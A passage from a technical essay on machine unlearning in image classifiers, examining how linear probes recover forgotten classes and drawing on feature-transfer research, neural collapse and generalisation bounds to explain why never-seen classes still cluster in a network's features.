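A short training run can move this border. Yong and colleagues trained their probe for ten epochs with stochastic gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.001. For a linear model with squared error, which is simpler than a real probe but behaves similarly, gradient descent completes the following share of the fit along a direction in feature space after T steps:

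1 − (1 − ηλ)^T

Here η is the learning rate and λ is the variance of the features in that direction. With batches of 128 pictures, ten epochs are about 3,900 steps. The probe then completes 98% of the fit in a direction with variance 1, but only 32% in a direction with variance 0.1. Retraining spreads the retained classes far apart. The features that distinguish the forgotten class may lie in directions with less variance, and a probe that stops early would miss much of them.

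The numbers fit this account. On the retained classes, Yong and colleagues' probe was only 0.48 points less accurate than the network's own head, while Gao and colleagues' probe was 4.25 points less accurate. But the account is still a guess, because Gao and colleagues don't state how they trained their probe. Momentum, a common setting, could make each step of the shorter run about ten times as effective, which would raise the 32% to 98%. Settling the question would require training both probes on the same features.

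### A misprint in the CIFAR-100 results

The 87.80% that Lee and colleagues print for their retrained CIFAR-100 networks is the misprint mentioned earlier. The combined score beside it is the harmonic mean of 100 minus the accuracy on forgotten classes, F, and the accuracy on retained classes, R:

HM = 2(100 − F)R / ((100 − F) + R)

The retained-class test accuracy is 73.10%. The formula gives 20.91 for F = 87.80, but the table lists 53.51, the exact result for F = 57.80. The same table has another copying error, since the retrained network's output accuracies for Tiny-ImageNet are identical to those for CIFAR-10.

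The corrected test figure is still three points above the 54.66% for training pictures, and the same gap appears on CIFAR-10. Both differences are within two standard errors, so chance could explain them. In a network that has never seen a class, the two figures should be nearly equal. A much higher score on the training pictures would suggest that the probe had overfitted or that the network had seen those pictures.

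### Starting from ImageNet weights

Pretraining makes the results on the larger datasets harder to interpret, because the networks may already have been trained on the forgotten classes in ImageNet. Lee and colleagues started their CIFAR-100 networks from weights trained on ImageNet-1K (1,000 classes) and their Tiny-ImageNet networks from weights trained on ImageNet-21K (about 21,000 classes). They acknowledge that retraining from such weights is not strictly from scratch.

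The table gives Gao and colleagues' results for both kinds of start. In each row, the network was retrained without a tenth of the classes. The share kept is the retrained network's probe accuracy on the forgotten classes divided by the original network's.

| Dataset | Source | Network | Starting weights | Original | Retrained | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Gao and colleagues | ResNet-18 | random | 75.90 | 60.94 | 80% |
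| CIFAR-100 | Gao and colleagues | vision transformer | ImageNet | 90.08 | 87.82 | 97% |
| CIFAR-100 | Lee and colleagues | ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 69.40 | 57.80 (corrected) | 83% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Gao and colleagues | ResNet-50 | random | 66.08 | 30.36 | 46% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Gao and colleagues | vision transformer | ImageNet | 85.68 | 81.44 | 95% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Lee and colleagues | vision transformer | ImageNet | 90.50 | 63.30 | 70% |

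In Gao and colleagues' work, the pretrained networks keep nearly everything, and on Tiny-ImageNet the share kept roughly doubles. But the type of network changes along with the starting weights, so pretraining may not be the only cause.

Lee and colleagues got lower results despite the pretraining, and their share on CIFAR-100 is close to what Gao and colleagues got from random weights. Pretraining could still have an effect, because the papers may also differ in how they trained the probe and which classes they removed. Longer training on the retained classes might also weaken features the network had learned for the forgotten ones. A clean test would pretrain two identical networks, one on all of ImageNet and one on ImageNet without the forgotten classes, and then treat them alike. Until someone does this, we can measure how much a probe recovers of an unseen class only in networks that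 started from random weights.

### Controls for a probe result

The original model's accuracy gives a ceiling for the probe's, but that ceiling depends on whether it is measured on training or test pictures. Lee and colleagues use training pictures, and plot the probe's accuracy on the forgotten class as a fraction of the original model's output accuracy. For their retrained CIFAR-10 network, this fraction is 42%. On test pictures, which give the fairer comparison, it would be 52%, mostly because the original model had fitted its training pictures closely.

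Comparing against a single retrained network isn't enough either. Habbati and colleagues found that results on CIFAR-10 varied by three to four points between training runs, although the average over ten forgotten classes was much steadier. A difference of a few points between an unlearned model and one retrained network may therefore be chance.

The random network must be given the same test as the retrained one, because the full linear probe and the centre computed from five pictures gave very different floors on CIFAR-100.

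A nonlinear probe shows whether a linear probe scores low because the features lack class structure or because flat boundaries can't use the structure that is there. The two probes give similar results for retrained models. Averaged over the 21 settings of Cai and colleagues, including those with frozen backbones, a small neural network recognised 80.94% of the forgotten-class pictures and a linear probe recognised 78.44%. The gap is large when someone has edited the features to defeat linear classifiers. After one such edit, LEACE, the linear probe recognised only 22.83%, while the neural network recognised 71.01%.

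Every recovery figure needs retained-class accuracy beside it, even when the test lets the whole network change. Yong and colleagues fine-tuned ten retrained CIFAR-10 networks on just five pictures of the forgotten class. Seven of them then recognised at least 90% of its test pictures, but their accuracy on the retained classes had fallen to between 36% and 58%.

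## How features learned on some classes serve others

A network retrained without ships must have learned its useful features for ships from other classes, such as trucks, frogs and birds. Researchers call this feature transfer. They studied it for years before class unlearning, mostly because a network already trained on a large dataset can learn a new task with less work when labels are scarce.

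### From edges to objects

Units in the first layer of an image network trained on photographs nearly always respond to edges at particular angles or to blobs of colour. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, note that this happens across datasets and training goals, even without labels. Such units are so common that researchers suspect a bug when a network lacks them. Later layers combine edges and colours into textures and then into parts of objects, such as wheels or eyes. The last layers before the head combine these features in ways that suit the training classes.

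Features change from general to specific between a network's early layers and its head. An edge detector is as useful for ships as for trucks, but the head's output for "truck" is of little use for anything else. A probe on a retrained network normally uses the last layer before the head, where features should be most specific to the retained classes, so it matters how specialised they are at that layer.

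### ImageNet split in half

Yosinski and colleagues measured, layer by layer, how well features learned on some classes serve others. Their experiment closely resembles retraining without classes. They randomly split ImageNet's 1,000 classes into two halves, A and B, each with 500 classes and about 645,000 images, and trained an eight-layer network on each half.

Next they copied the first n layers of network A, froze them, put new layers with random weights on top, and trained only the new layers on half B. If the copied layers are general, the result should be as accurate on half B as network B, which trained on that half from the start. They did this for every n from 1 to 7, in both directions and over four random splits. (Training one network took nine and a half days on a single graphics processor of the time.)

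With n = 7, all seven layers come from network A and only the head is new, so this is a linear probe on 500 classes that the feature extractor never trained on. Network B, which did train on these classes, recognised 62.5% of their test pictures. With network A's layers, accuracy was about 8 points lower, at roughly 54.5%, or about 87% of network B's accuracy. Guessing would give 0.2%.

That is a larger share than most of the classification probes kept in the unlearning studies, but this test is easier. The new head chooses only among the 500 new classes, so it can't confuse them with the classes in half A, whereas a probe on a retrained network has to tell forgotten classes from retained ones. Network A also had far more to learn from than a CIFAR-10 network trained on nine classes and 45,000 small pictures.

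### Two causes of the loss

Features from network A can do worse on half B because they are too specific to half A. Yosinski and colleagues found that they can also do worse because of how the network was cut. Neighbouring layers adjust to each other during training (co-adaptation). If someone freezes the lower layers and retrains the upper ones from random weights, training may not restore an equally good match between them.

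To separate the two causes, the researchers ran a control in which they copied the first n layers of network B, froze them and trained new upper layers on half B again. The classes stay the same here, so any loss must come from the cut. The total loss is then the sum of two differences:

acc(B) − acc(A→B) = [acc(B) − acc(B→B)] + [acc(B→B) − acc(A→B)]

Here acc(B) is the accuracy of network B, acc(B→B) is that of the control, and acc(A→B) is that of the network with layers from A. The first bracket measures the accuracy lost to broken co-adaptation, and the second measures the accuracy lost to feature specificity.

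The first two layers transferred almost perfectly. Accuracy fell slightly with three copied layers and more with four to seven. When the network was cut after layer 3, 4 or 5, most of the loss came from separating layers that had co-adapted. When it was cut after layer 6 or 7, most of the loss came from the copied features being specific to their original task. The control was nearly as good as network B again at these later cuts, probably because so little was left to relearn.

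A probe replaces only the head, where broken co-adaptation hardly matters, so a low probe score on a forgotten class mostly reflects the features. The probes on the original CIFAR-10 networks are consistent with this, since they were about as accurate as the networks' own heads.

Yosinski and colleagues also let the copied layers keep training on half B. These networks were on average 1.6 points more accurate than network B, and 2.1 points more accurate when at least five layers came from network A. A control trained for just as long on half B alone gained almost nothing, so longer training doesn't explain the improvement. Some benefit of training on the first 500 classes therefore remained after 450,000 further training steps on other classes. Approximate unlearning usually involves far less further training, so some effect of the forgotten class could easily remain too.

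### Animals from a network trained on objects

With a random split, most classes have relatives in both halves. ImageNet has 13 classes of cats, from tabbies to cheetahs, and each half gets about six or seven of them. Network A has therefore learned to tell some cats apart before anyone tests its features on the others.

Yosinski and colleagues avoided this with a second split, into 551 classes of man-made things and 449 classes of natural things. With all seven layers copied, accuracy fell by 25 points instead of 8. The gap between the two kinds of split grew with the number of copied layers, as one would expect if the early layers are general and the late ones specific.

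Features learned on the other side of this split were still much better than random ones. With three or more layers of random filters, accuracy fell almost to chance. But this comparison makes random features look worse than they are, because the network with three random layers failed to train properly. The probe on an untrained ResNet-18 is a cleaner baseline, because fitting a linear classifier doesn't have this problem.

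### Five levels of distance

Two splits give only two degrees of similarity. In *Concept Generalization in Visual Representation Learning*, Sariyildiz, Kalantidis and colleagues (2020) built a finer scale called ImageNet-CoG. The usual ImageNet dataset of 1,000 classes belongs to a collection of 21,841, all of which appear in WordNet, a hierarchy of concepts drawn up by linguists. The researchers measured how far each unused class is from the usual 1,000 in this hierarchy.

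Their measure, Lin similarity, compares two concepts c₁ and c₂ through the most specific category that contains both, written LCS:

sim(c₁, c₂) = 2·IC(LCS) / (IC(c₁) + IC(c₂)), with IC(c) = −log p(c)

Here p(c) is the share of all concepts that fall under c, so narrow categories have high information content (IC). A made-up hierarchy might have 10,000 concepts, of which 10 are breeds of cat and 5,000 are physical objects. With base-10 logarithms, a single breed has an IC of 4, "cat" has 3 and "physical object" has 0.3. Two breeds of cat then have a similarity of 2 × 3 / 8 = 0.75, and a breed of cat and a kind of truck have 2 × 0.3 / 8 = 0.075, if "physical object" is the narrowest category they share.

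Sariyildiz and colleagues measured each unseen class's similarity to ImageNet as its similarity to the closest of the 1,000 seen classes. After removing unsuitable classes, they ranked the remaining 5,146 and formed five levels of 1,000 classes each, from most similar (L1) to least similar (L5). They then froze networks trained on the seen classes and trained a separate linear classifier on their features for each level, with 732 to 1,300 training pictures per class. The table gives the percentage of test pictures that four of their 31 models classified correctly.

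| Model | Seen classes | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.8 | 67.9 | 63.1 | 59.0 | 58.1 | 52.0 |
| ResNet-50 with CutMix | 78.3 | 64.8 | 58.5 | 54.7 | 52.9 | 45.8 |
| DeiT-S (vision transformer) | 79.6 | 69.0 | 63.4 | 59.1 | 57.9 | 51.5 |
| ResNet-50 trained with DINO | 74.8 | 71.1 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 62.6 | 57.6 |

The ordinary ResNet-50 loses 8 points on the nearest unseen classes and 24 on the most distant ones, close to the 8 and 25 points that Yosinski and colleagues found with a much older network. The two experiments aren't quite comparable, though, because Yosinski and colleagues compared two networks on the same classes, while the columns of this table contain different classes. The distant classes could simply be harder to tell apart.

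Sariyildiz and colleagues checked whether difficulty explained the drop by fine-tuning the whole ResNet-50 on each level. The frozen features fell further behind the fine-tuned network as the distance grew, so difficulty alone doesn't explain it.

DINO trains a network without labels, roughly by teaching it to give similar outputs for altered versions of the same picture. The DINO network used the same training pictures and architecture as the ordinary ResNet-50. It is 1 point worse on the seen classes but 5.6 points better on L5. Its accuracy falls by 17 points from the seen classes to L5, compared with 24 for the ordinary network. Since DINO used no labels, its fall must come from the choice of training pictures or the difficulty of the levels. This suggests that only about 7 of the ordinary network's 24 points come from fitting the labels of the seen classes. The estimate is rough because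 the two training methods also differ in other ways.

The two models with the best results on the seen classes do worst on L5. DeiT-S beats the ordinary ResNet-50 by 3.8 points on the seen classes, but its lead shrinks to 1.1 points on L1 and is gone by L4. CutMix, which blends training images and their labels, raises accuracy on the seen classes by 2.5 points but lowers it by 6.2 points on L5. The comparison is several years old, and newer transformers may behave differently. A larger transformer in the same study, trained partly to imitate another network, was about as good as the DINO network on L5.

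An "unseen" class may still have appeared in the training pictures without its label. Sariyildiz and colleagues looked through some of the pictures that their classifiers confidently assigned to classes from the wrong set, and found several cases where this had arguably happened. It can also happen in class unlearning, because deleting every picture labelled "ship" doesn't remove pictures labelled "bird" that have a ship in the background.

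### Distant classes need more labels

The same study measured how accuracy depends on the number of labelled pictures per class. Resolving the previous section's puzzle about five labels and five thousand requires this kind of data, though the study used other datasets and much larger networks. The figures below are for the ordinary ResNet-50.

| Labelled pictures per class | Seen classes | L1 | L5 |
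|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.0 | 25.9 | 12.2 |
| 16 | 71.0 | 53.2 | 33.8 |
| 128 | 74.6 | 61.9 | 44.4 |
| all (732 to 1,300) | 75.8 | 67.9 | 52.0 |

With 16 labels, the linear classifier reaches 94% of its full-set accuracy on the seen classes, 78% on L1 and only 65% on L5. Training has already grouped the pictures of each seen class together, so a few labels are enough to locate it. Pictures of a distant class are more scattered, so the classifier needs many examples to find a boundary.

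Even one label per class gives accuracy far above the 0.1% expected from guessing. But a probe trained on thousands of labels can make a distant class look nearly as well organised as a close one. On L5, the ordinary network reaches 69% of its accuracy on the seen classes with all the labels, but only 27% with one label per class.

### Better networks usually have better features

Cai and colleagues found that probes recover more of a forgotten class when the network is more accurate on the other classes. Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) had found a similar pattern in transfer learning years earlier. In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, they tested 16 networks, with ImageNet accuracies from 71.6% to 80.8%, on 12 other datasets, including food, flowers, pets, cars and textures. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and average accuracy on the new datasets was 0.99 when they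 trained a linear classifier on each network's frozen features, and 0.96 when they fine-tuned the whole network.

The correlation of 0.99 holds only because the researchers trained all the networks with the same settings. When they first tried networks that others had published, the correlation was low and not statistically significant. They traced this to four details of training: label smoothing, which trains a network to be slightly less than certain of the correct class; dropout, which switches off random units during training; an extra head partway through the network; and a missing scale parameter in the normalisation layers.

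Together these details changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one point, but their effect on transfer with frozen features was about as large as the gap between the best and worst of the 16 networks. They mattered much less after fine-tuning, which can repair the features. CutMix, as described above, similarly helped on the training classes and hurt on new ones.

Two retrained networks could therefore have the same accuracy on the retained classes but differ a lot in how well a probe recovers the forgotten one. This may be another reason the CIFAR-10 results range from 44% to 77%, and it is a good reason for unlearning papers to state their training settings in full. Someone could also lower the recovery figure just by adding label smoothing, without changing which data the network trained on.

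### What the other classes have to teach

The probe on an untrained network did not show what about the retained classes makes the features useful. In *Towards Understanding the Transferability of Deep Representations*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2019) trained two ResNet-50 networks on the same pictures from Caltech-101, a collection of pictures of common things. One learned to name the object, and the other learned to name the colour of the upper part of the picture. The researchers then fine-tuned both networks on Webcam, a small dataset of objects. The network that had learned objects did much better than one trained on Webcam from scratch, while the network that had learned colours did no better.

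Besides showing the network the right pictures, training therefore has to set a task that requires the kind of distinction the new classes need. Labels are one way to set such a task, but the DINO results show that a network can learn features for new objects without them.

How well features transfer also depends on the pictures they were learned from. Liu and colleagues trained one small network on handwritten digits, one on the same digits upside down and one on pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned each on 600 photographs of house numbers. Training on upright digits helped a great deal, training on upside-down digits helped slightly less, and training on clothing barely helped.

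For transfer, a wide range of classes can matter more than a large number of pictures. Fayek, Cavedon and Wu (2018), in *On the Transferability of Representations in Neural Networks Between Datasets and Tasks*, trained a 40-layer network on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. They then froze more and more of the layers and retrained the rest on one of the other datasets. Features from CIFAR-10 worked better for CIFAR-100 than features from SVHN did, although the SVHN network had trained on about 598,000 pictures and the CIFAR-10 network on 45,000. A network can learn to classify even a large set of digit pictures without learning features for fur or wheels.

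For ordinary photographs, the effects of the number of classes and the number of pictures are harder to separate. In *What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?*, Huh, Agrawal and Efros (2016) asked how a fixed number of training pictures should be divided into classes. They trained networks on various subsets of ImageNet and tested the features on other tasks. Kornblith and colleagues note that this study and another reached conflicting conclusions about whether the number of classes or the number of pictures per class matters more.

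The unlearning results don't settle this either, because leaving out classes also removes pictures. Forgetting three CIFAR-10 classes instead of one shrinks the training set from 45,000 to 35,000 pictures. One could test the effect of size by leaving out one class and removing pictures from the other nine until 35,000 remain.

Longer training does not always improve transfer. Liu and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on food photographs and fine-tuned it on bird species at various stages of that training. Accuracy on birds rose steeply and then declined, even though accuracy on food kept improving. Cai and colleagues, however, found that recovery of a forgotten class rose during retraining. A forgotten class comes from the same dataset as the retained classes, while birds have little in common with food. Both findings could therefore hold if late training improves features that help with similar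 classes but not with very different ones.

### Which forgotten classes should be easy to recover

If transfer depends on similarity, some missing classes should be easier to recover than others. ImageNet has 118 dog classes. A network retrained without one of them still has to tell the other 117 apart, so it needs features for coats, ears and muzzles, and these should also help identify the missing breed. A class that shares little with the rest, such as the only plant in a dataset of vehicles, should be much harder to recover.

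One similar class in the training data may not be enough to keep a missing class distinct, though. A network trained on many breeds of dog has to represent the differences between them. Training on a single "dog" class instead favors ignoring those differences, so the features of a missing animal that looks like a dog may fall among those of the dogs. CIFAR-10 is more like the single-class case, with one class each for cats, dogs, cars and trucks. WordNet similarity to the nearest retained class would not capture this difference, because it doesn't count how many related classes the network has had to separate.

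Cars give some evidence that features learned on broad classes help less with finer distinctions. The ImageNet training set contains 12,455 pictures of cars, more than the 8,144 in Stanford Cars, a dataset of 196 car models. But ImageNet sorts its cars into only ten broad classes, such as sports cars. Kornblith and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet hardly helped their best network distinguish car models. Its accuracy was 93.3% after fine-tuning and 92.7% when trained from scratch.

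Liu and colleagues found an error of 24.2% on Stanford Cars with a frozen ImageNet network, and 14.0% when they fine-tuned it. On the common objects of Caltech-101, the errors were 6.2% and 4.6%. Car models are harder to tell apart in any case, but fine-tuning cut the error on them by about ten points, which shows that the frozen features lacked distinctions that the network could learn.

The averages from the unlearning studies are too coarse to test the prediction for single classes. Recovery on Tiny-ImageNet varied widely from class to class, but a mean and a standard deviation don't show whether the classes that were easier to recover were the ones with many related classes.

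The CIFAR-100 results of Gao and colleagues are at least in the expected direction. A probe recovered more of a single forgotten class, whose four related classes were still in the training data, than of two whole forgotten groups of related classes. But the two cases also differ in the other ways described earlier.

A cleaner test would retrain two CIFAR-100 networks, each without maples and four other classes. The four would be the remaining tree classes for one network and unrelated classes for the other. Both networks would train on 95 classes and 47,500 pictures, and the same kind of probe would pick out maples from all 100 classes. If related classes supply the useful features, the probe should recover fewer maples from the network trained without any trees.

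## Why a never-seen class forms its own cluster

Suppose four classes differ only in whether they have wings (x₁) and wheels (x₂). Frogs are (0, 0), cars are (0, 1), birds are (1, 0), and airplanes are (1, 1). We train a network on only frogs, cars and birds. It has to detect wings to tell birds from frogs, and wheels to tell cars from frogs. If its features are exactly these two attributes, it maps airplanes to (1, 1), where there are no training pictures. The probe x₁ + x₂ > 1.5 then separates airplanes from the other classes, because the sum is 2 for an airplane, 1 for a car or a bird, and 0 for a frog.

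Training usually moves the classes away from the corners of a square and spreads them evenly around a common centre. With three classes, the centres then form an equilateral triangle. Call them μ₁ for frogs, μ₂ for cars and μ₃ for birds, each a vector of length 1, with μ₁ + μ₂ + μ₃ = 0. If the map from attributes to features is affine (a linear map plus a constant), the three retained classes determine it completely:

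f(x₁, x₂) = μ₁ + x₁(μ₃ − μ₁) + x₂(μ₂ − μ₁)

An airplane is therefore at μ₂ + μ₃ − μ₁, which equals −2μ₁ because μ₂ + μ₃ = −μ₁. With frogs at (0, 1), cars at (−0.87, −0.5) and birds at (0.87, −0.5), airplanes are at (0, −2), well outside the triangle formed by the other three classes. They are 1.73 from both cars and birds, the same as the distance between any two retained classes. A probe can identify airplanes just by checking whether the second coordinate is below −1.25.

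Real networks are not affine, and the training data don't fully determine where airplanes go. A network could learn the two features "wheels" and "wings without wheels", which separate frogs, cars and birds just as well but put airplanes exactly where cars are. Or it could learn one detector for each whole class. None of the three would respond to an airplane, which would therefore sit at a distance of 1 from every class. A new centre could still identify it, though with less room for error. No training picture has both wings and wheels, so nothing in the data favours one of these solutions over the others. The high recovery figures suggest that real networks seldom merge a missing class completely with a retained one.

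### When the missing class needs a new attribute

Suppose the missing class is toads, and toads differ from frogs only in having warts. The network can classify frogs, cars and birds without detecting warts. If its features don't encode warts, toads and frogs get the same feature vectors, and no probe can separate the two.

Whether the network encodes an attribute can depend on whether that attribute varies within the retained classes. If some of the training frogs have bumpy skin and others have smooth skin, training favours features that ignore the difference, as it does with the breeds in a single "dog" class. If skin never varies in the training pictures, training has no reason to favour such features, and the network's initial random filters may preserve some trace of warts.

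A forgotten class probably shares many attributes with the retained classes, but it may also have some that the network never needed to classify them.

### Neural collapse

The even spread of the triangle is part of a pattern that Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020 and named neural collapse. It appears late in training, when the error on the training pictures is close to zero. Gao and colleagues list four properties:

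1. The feature vectors of each class shrink towards the class centre.
2. The class centres, measured from their common mean, become equally long and spread as far apart as possible.
3. The head's row of weights for each class points in the same direction as the class centre.
4. The head gives the same answers as the nearest-centre rule.

The arrangement of the centres is called a simplex equiangular tight frame. With K classes, the cosine of the angle between any two centres is

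cos θ = −1/(K − 1)

The angle between any two class centres is 120 degrees for three classes, about 97 degrees for nine and just over 90 degrees for 99. The K centres span K − 1 dimensions, so a CIFAR-10 network retrained without one class needs only 8 of its 512 dimensions for the centres of the other nine.

The even spread of the class centres also keeps airplanes separate from frogs in the example, provided the map is affine. Without the even spread, a network could separate its three classes with a single feature, wings minus wheels, which is 1 for birds, 0 for frogs and −1 for cars. Airplanes have both wings and wheels, so they would get 0, the same as frogs. Three equally distant centres form a triangle and can't fit on a line, so the features have to preserve both attributes.

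Neural collapse is an idealisation that real networks only approach. Its four properties also describe only the pictures the network was trained on, so we need a separate argument to show that classes it has never seen will cluster too.

### Measuring how tightly two classes cluster

Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, offered such an argument. They measure clustering for one pair of classes at a time, with the class-distance normalised variance:

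V = (Var₁ + Var₂) / (2‖μ₁ − μ₂‖²)

μ₁ and μ₂ are the two class centres, and Var is the average squared distance of a class's feature vectors from their centre. V is small when both classes are compact relative to the distance between their centres.

For example, suppose the network has one feature, and two pictures of class 1 have the values 1 and 3. Their centre is 2 and their variance is 1. Two pictures of class 2 have the values 10 and 14, so their centre is 12 and their variance is 4. Then V = (1 + 4) / (2 × 100) = 0.025, and the classes are easy to separate. If the class 2 values were 3 and 7 instead, their centre would be 5 and V would rise to 5/18, about 0.28. The nearest-centre rule would then misclassify the class 2 picture at 3, because it is closer to the centre of class 1.

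Only the looser class has a picture misclassified in this example. Galanti, György and Hutter later made V one-sided in *Generalization Bounds for Few-Shot Transfer Learning with Pretrained Classifiers* (2022), dividing the variance of a single class by the squared distance. This gives 0.11 for class 1 and 0.44 for class 2. The same asymmetry probably explains much of why the nearest-centre rule did so much worse on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class than on the retained ones. A forgotten class can have its own centre even if the rule assigns many of its pictures to tighter neighbouring classes.

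### From training classes to new classes

The argument in the 2021 paper has three steps. First, if V is small on the training pictures of two classes, it should also be small on new pictures of those classes. The possible gap between the two values shrinks roughly as 1/√m, where m is the number of training pictures per class.

The second step treats whole classes as data points. Ordinary learning theory assumes that training and test pictures come from the same distribution, and infers that a rule that works on many training pictures will work on new ones. Galanti and his co-authors likewise assume that the training classes and the new classes come independently from one distribution over classes. A feature extractor that gives a small V for many pairs of training classes should then give a small V for a new pair as well. The gap between V on training pairs and V on new pairs shrinks roughly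 as 1/√l, where l is the number of training classes.

The last step turns V into an error rate. Suppose we know both class centres exactly. A picture of class 1 can be closer to μ₂ only if it lies at least half the distance ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖ from μ₁. By Markov's inequality, the share of such pictures is at most Var₁ divided by a quarter of the squared distance, which is 4V when the two variances are equal. With k classes there are k − 1 wrong centres to consider, and with only n labelled pictures per class the centres themselves are uncertain. The bound for the nearest-centre rule is

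error ≤ 16(k − 1)V(1 + 1/n)

This is a weak guarantee. With five classes and five labeled examples of each, the bound on the error rate is 76.8V. Random guessing is wrong 80% of the time, so the bound is better than guessing only if V is below about 0.01.

The actual error can be much lower, because the bound covers the worst case, where all of each class's spread lies along the line to the other centre. If the spread is equal in all directions, only 1/p of the variance lies along that line, where p is the number of features. With 256 features and V = 1, the standard deviation along the line is one-sixteenth of the distance between the centres. The halfway point is then eight standard deviations from each centre, so almost no picture crosses it when the centres are known. Real features are less evenly spread, but classes with V near 1 can still be easy to separate.

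### Repairing the proof

The second paper points out two flaws in the first. V divides by the squared distance between centres, so a few pairs of classes with nearly identical centres can make its average very large or even infinite while the error stays small. The first bound also depends on the smallest distance between any two possible classes under any feature extractor that training might have produced. If one of these extractors gives every picture the same features, this distance is zero and the bound is useless.

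Galanti and colleagues therefore bound the error on new classes directly. In outline, their main theorem is

error ≤ C(k − 1)V̄ + terms that shrink as n²/√m and 1/√l

where C is a constant and V̄ is the average one-sided V over pairs of training classes, measured on the training pictures. The remaining terms also grow with the size of the network's weights and shrink as the two closest training centres move apart. Oddly, the bound gets worse as the number n of labelled pictures increases. The researchers regard this as a probable artefact of the proof.

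They call the theorem a proof of concept and acknowledge that its bounds are typically loose. In the full version, one of the terms with 1/√l has a constant of 14,200, so even if every other factor in that term were 1, it would fall below 1 only with more than 200 million training classes. The theorem gives a reason to expect better clustering as the number of training classes grows, but it can't be used to predict the accuracy of any network in this field.

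### Experiments on Mini-ImageNet

Mini-ImageNet has 100 ImageNet classes with 600 small pictures each. Researchers use 64 of the classes for training and keep 20 others for testing. Galanti and colleagues trained networks on between 5 and 60 randomly chosen training classes and then froze the features. They repeatedly drew five of the test classes, fitted a linear classifier to a few labelled pictures from each class, and tested it on 100 other pictures per class.

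V fell during training, both on the training pictures and on new pictures of the same classes. Networks trained on more classes ended with a higher V on those classes, because more classes are harder to fit, but with a lower V and higher accuracy on new classes. The networks trained on only five classes clustered their own classes best and new classes worst, so clustering the training classes tightly is not enough to cluster new classes well without a wide range of training classes.

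Even with 60 training classes, V on the new classes levelled off above 1, so the clusters were much looser than neural collapse would suggest. At V = 1, the 2021 bound for five classes with five labels each allows an error of 7,680%. The best version of the method nevertheless classified about three-quarters of the pictures correctly, compared with 20% for guessing. The table gives its accuracy on Mini-ImageNet and on two datasets made from CIFAR-100.

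| Dataset | Test classes | One label per class | Five labels per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ImageNet | random ImageNet classes | 61.27 | 74.74 |
| CIFAR-FS | random CIFAR-100 classes | 72.37 | 82.94 |
| FC-100 | four whole groups of related classes | 45.81 | 56.85 |

CIFAR-FS and FC-100 take their images from the same source and have almost the same number of training classes (64 and 60). CIFAR-FS splits the classes at random, so many test classes have relatives in the training data. FC-100 puts each group of related classes entirely on one side of the split, so no test class has a relative from its own group in the training data, and accuracy with five labels is 26 points lower than on CIFAR-FS. This supports the earlier prediction that a class is harder to recover when its whole group is missing, and it shows how much recovery depends on the new classes coming from the same distribution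 as the old ones.

Some of the 26 points come from the similarity of the test classes to each other, not from the missing relatives. Any five classes chosen from four groups include at least two from the same group, so every FC-100 test involves telling related classes apart, while a CIFAR-FS test often doesn't.

### One forgotten class

Class unlearning only partly meets this theory's assumptions. Gao and colleagues leave out each CIFAR-10 class in turn and average the results, so the forgotten class is in effect chosen at random from the ten, and assuming a common distribution is reasonable for the average. The assumption fails when they remove two whole groups from CIFAR-100. It may also fail in practice, since someone who asks a service to forget a class has a particular class in mind. Even with a guarantee about the average class, that particular class could merge completely with a retained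 one.

There are also few training classes. The factor 1/√l is 0.33 with the nine retained classes of CIFAR-10, 0.10 with 99 classes and 0.07 with 199. The theory is therefore weakest for CIFAR-10, where the recovery figures are most reliable.

The theorems also address a different task. Like the experiment that split ImageNet in half, they are about telling new classes from one another, not from old ones. Old classes are more compact, which should make them easier to tell from a new class. But training has shaped the features of the old classes and not those of the new one, so an old class and a new one don't form a random pair. The theorems don't bound how often toads end up among the frogs.

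### Tighter training classes can transfer worse

The toad example suggests that collapse can do harm. If all frogs end up at exactly the same point, the features lose every difference between them, including any needed to recognize a new class.

Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, tested this with nine loss functions, the quantities that training minimises. They trained eight ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with each loss, froze the features and fitted linear classifiers for eight other datasets. They measured class separation as

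R² = 1 − d_within / d_total

where d_within is the average distance between two pictures of the same class and d_total is the average distance between any two pictures. The distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between the feature vectors. R² is 1 when every class has collapsed to a single direction. The table shows five of the losses, with accuracies in percent.

| Loss | ImageNet | R² | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Food | Cars |
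|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | 77.0 | 0.349 | 92.4 | 76.9 | 74.6 | 60.3 |
| Label smoothing | 77.6 | 0.420 | 91.6 | 75.2 | 72.7 | 54.8 |
| Logit penalty | 77.7 | 0.601 | 90.2 | 72.3 | 68.1 | 48.3 |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9 | 0.641 | 89.9 | 71.3 | 62.0 | 36.7 |
| Squared error | 77.2 | 0.845 | 82.2 | 56.3 | 39.8 | 15.3 |

Softmax cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, gave the lowest accuracy on ImageNet and the lowest class separation of the nine losses, but the best features for most of the new datasets. Across the nine losses, the rank correlation between class separation and average accuracy on the new datasets was −0.93.

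Losses differ in many ways, so this correlation could have another cause. To test this, the researchers varied only the temperature of the cosine softmax loss, which scores each class by the angle between the feature vector and the class's row in the head. Raising the temperature from 0.05 to 0.08 left ImageNet accuracy at 77.6%, but class separation rose from 0.634 to 0.770 and accuracy on car models fell from 38.6% to 25.7%. This is good evidence that increasing the separation between training classes makes the features worse for other classes, even when accuracy on the training classes doesn't change.

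Greater separation did help with the original classes. When Kornblith and colleagues replaced the ImageNet head with one fitted on 40,000 pictures that the networks hadn't trained on, the features with greater separation did better. Slightly greater separation also gave slightly better results on the pets dataset, where 25 of the 37 breeds are ImageNet classes. The researchers conclude that such features are overfitted to the training classes rather than to the training pictures.

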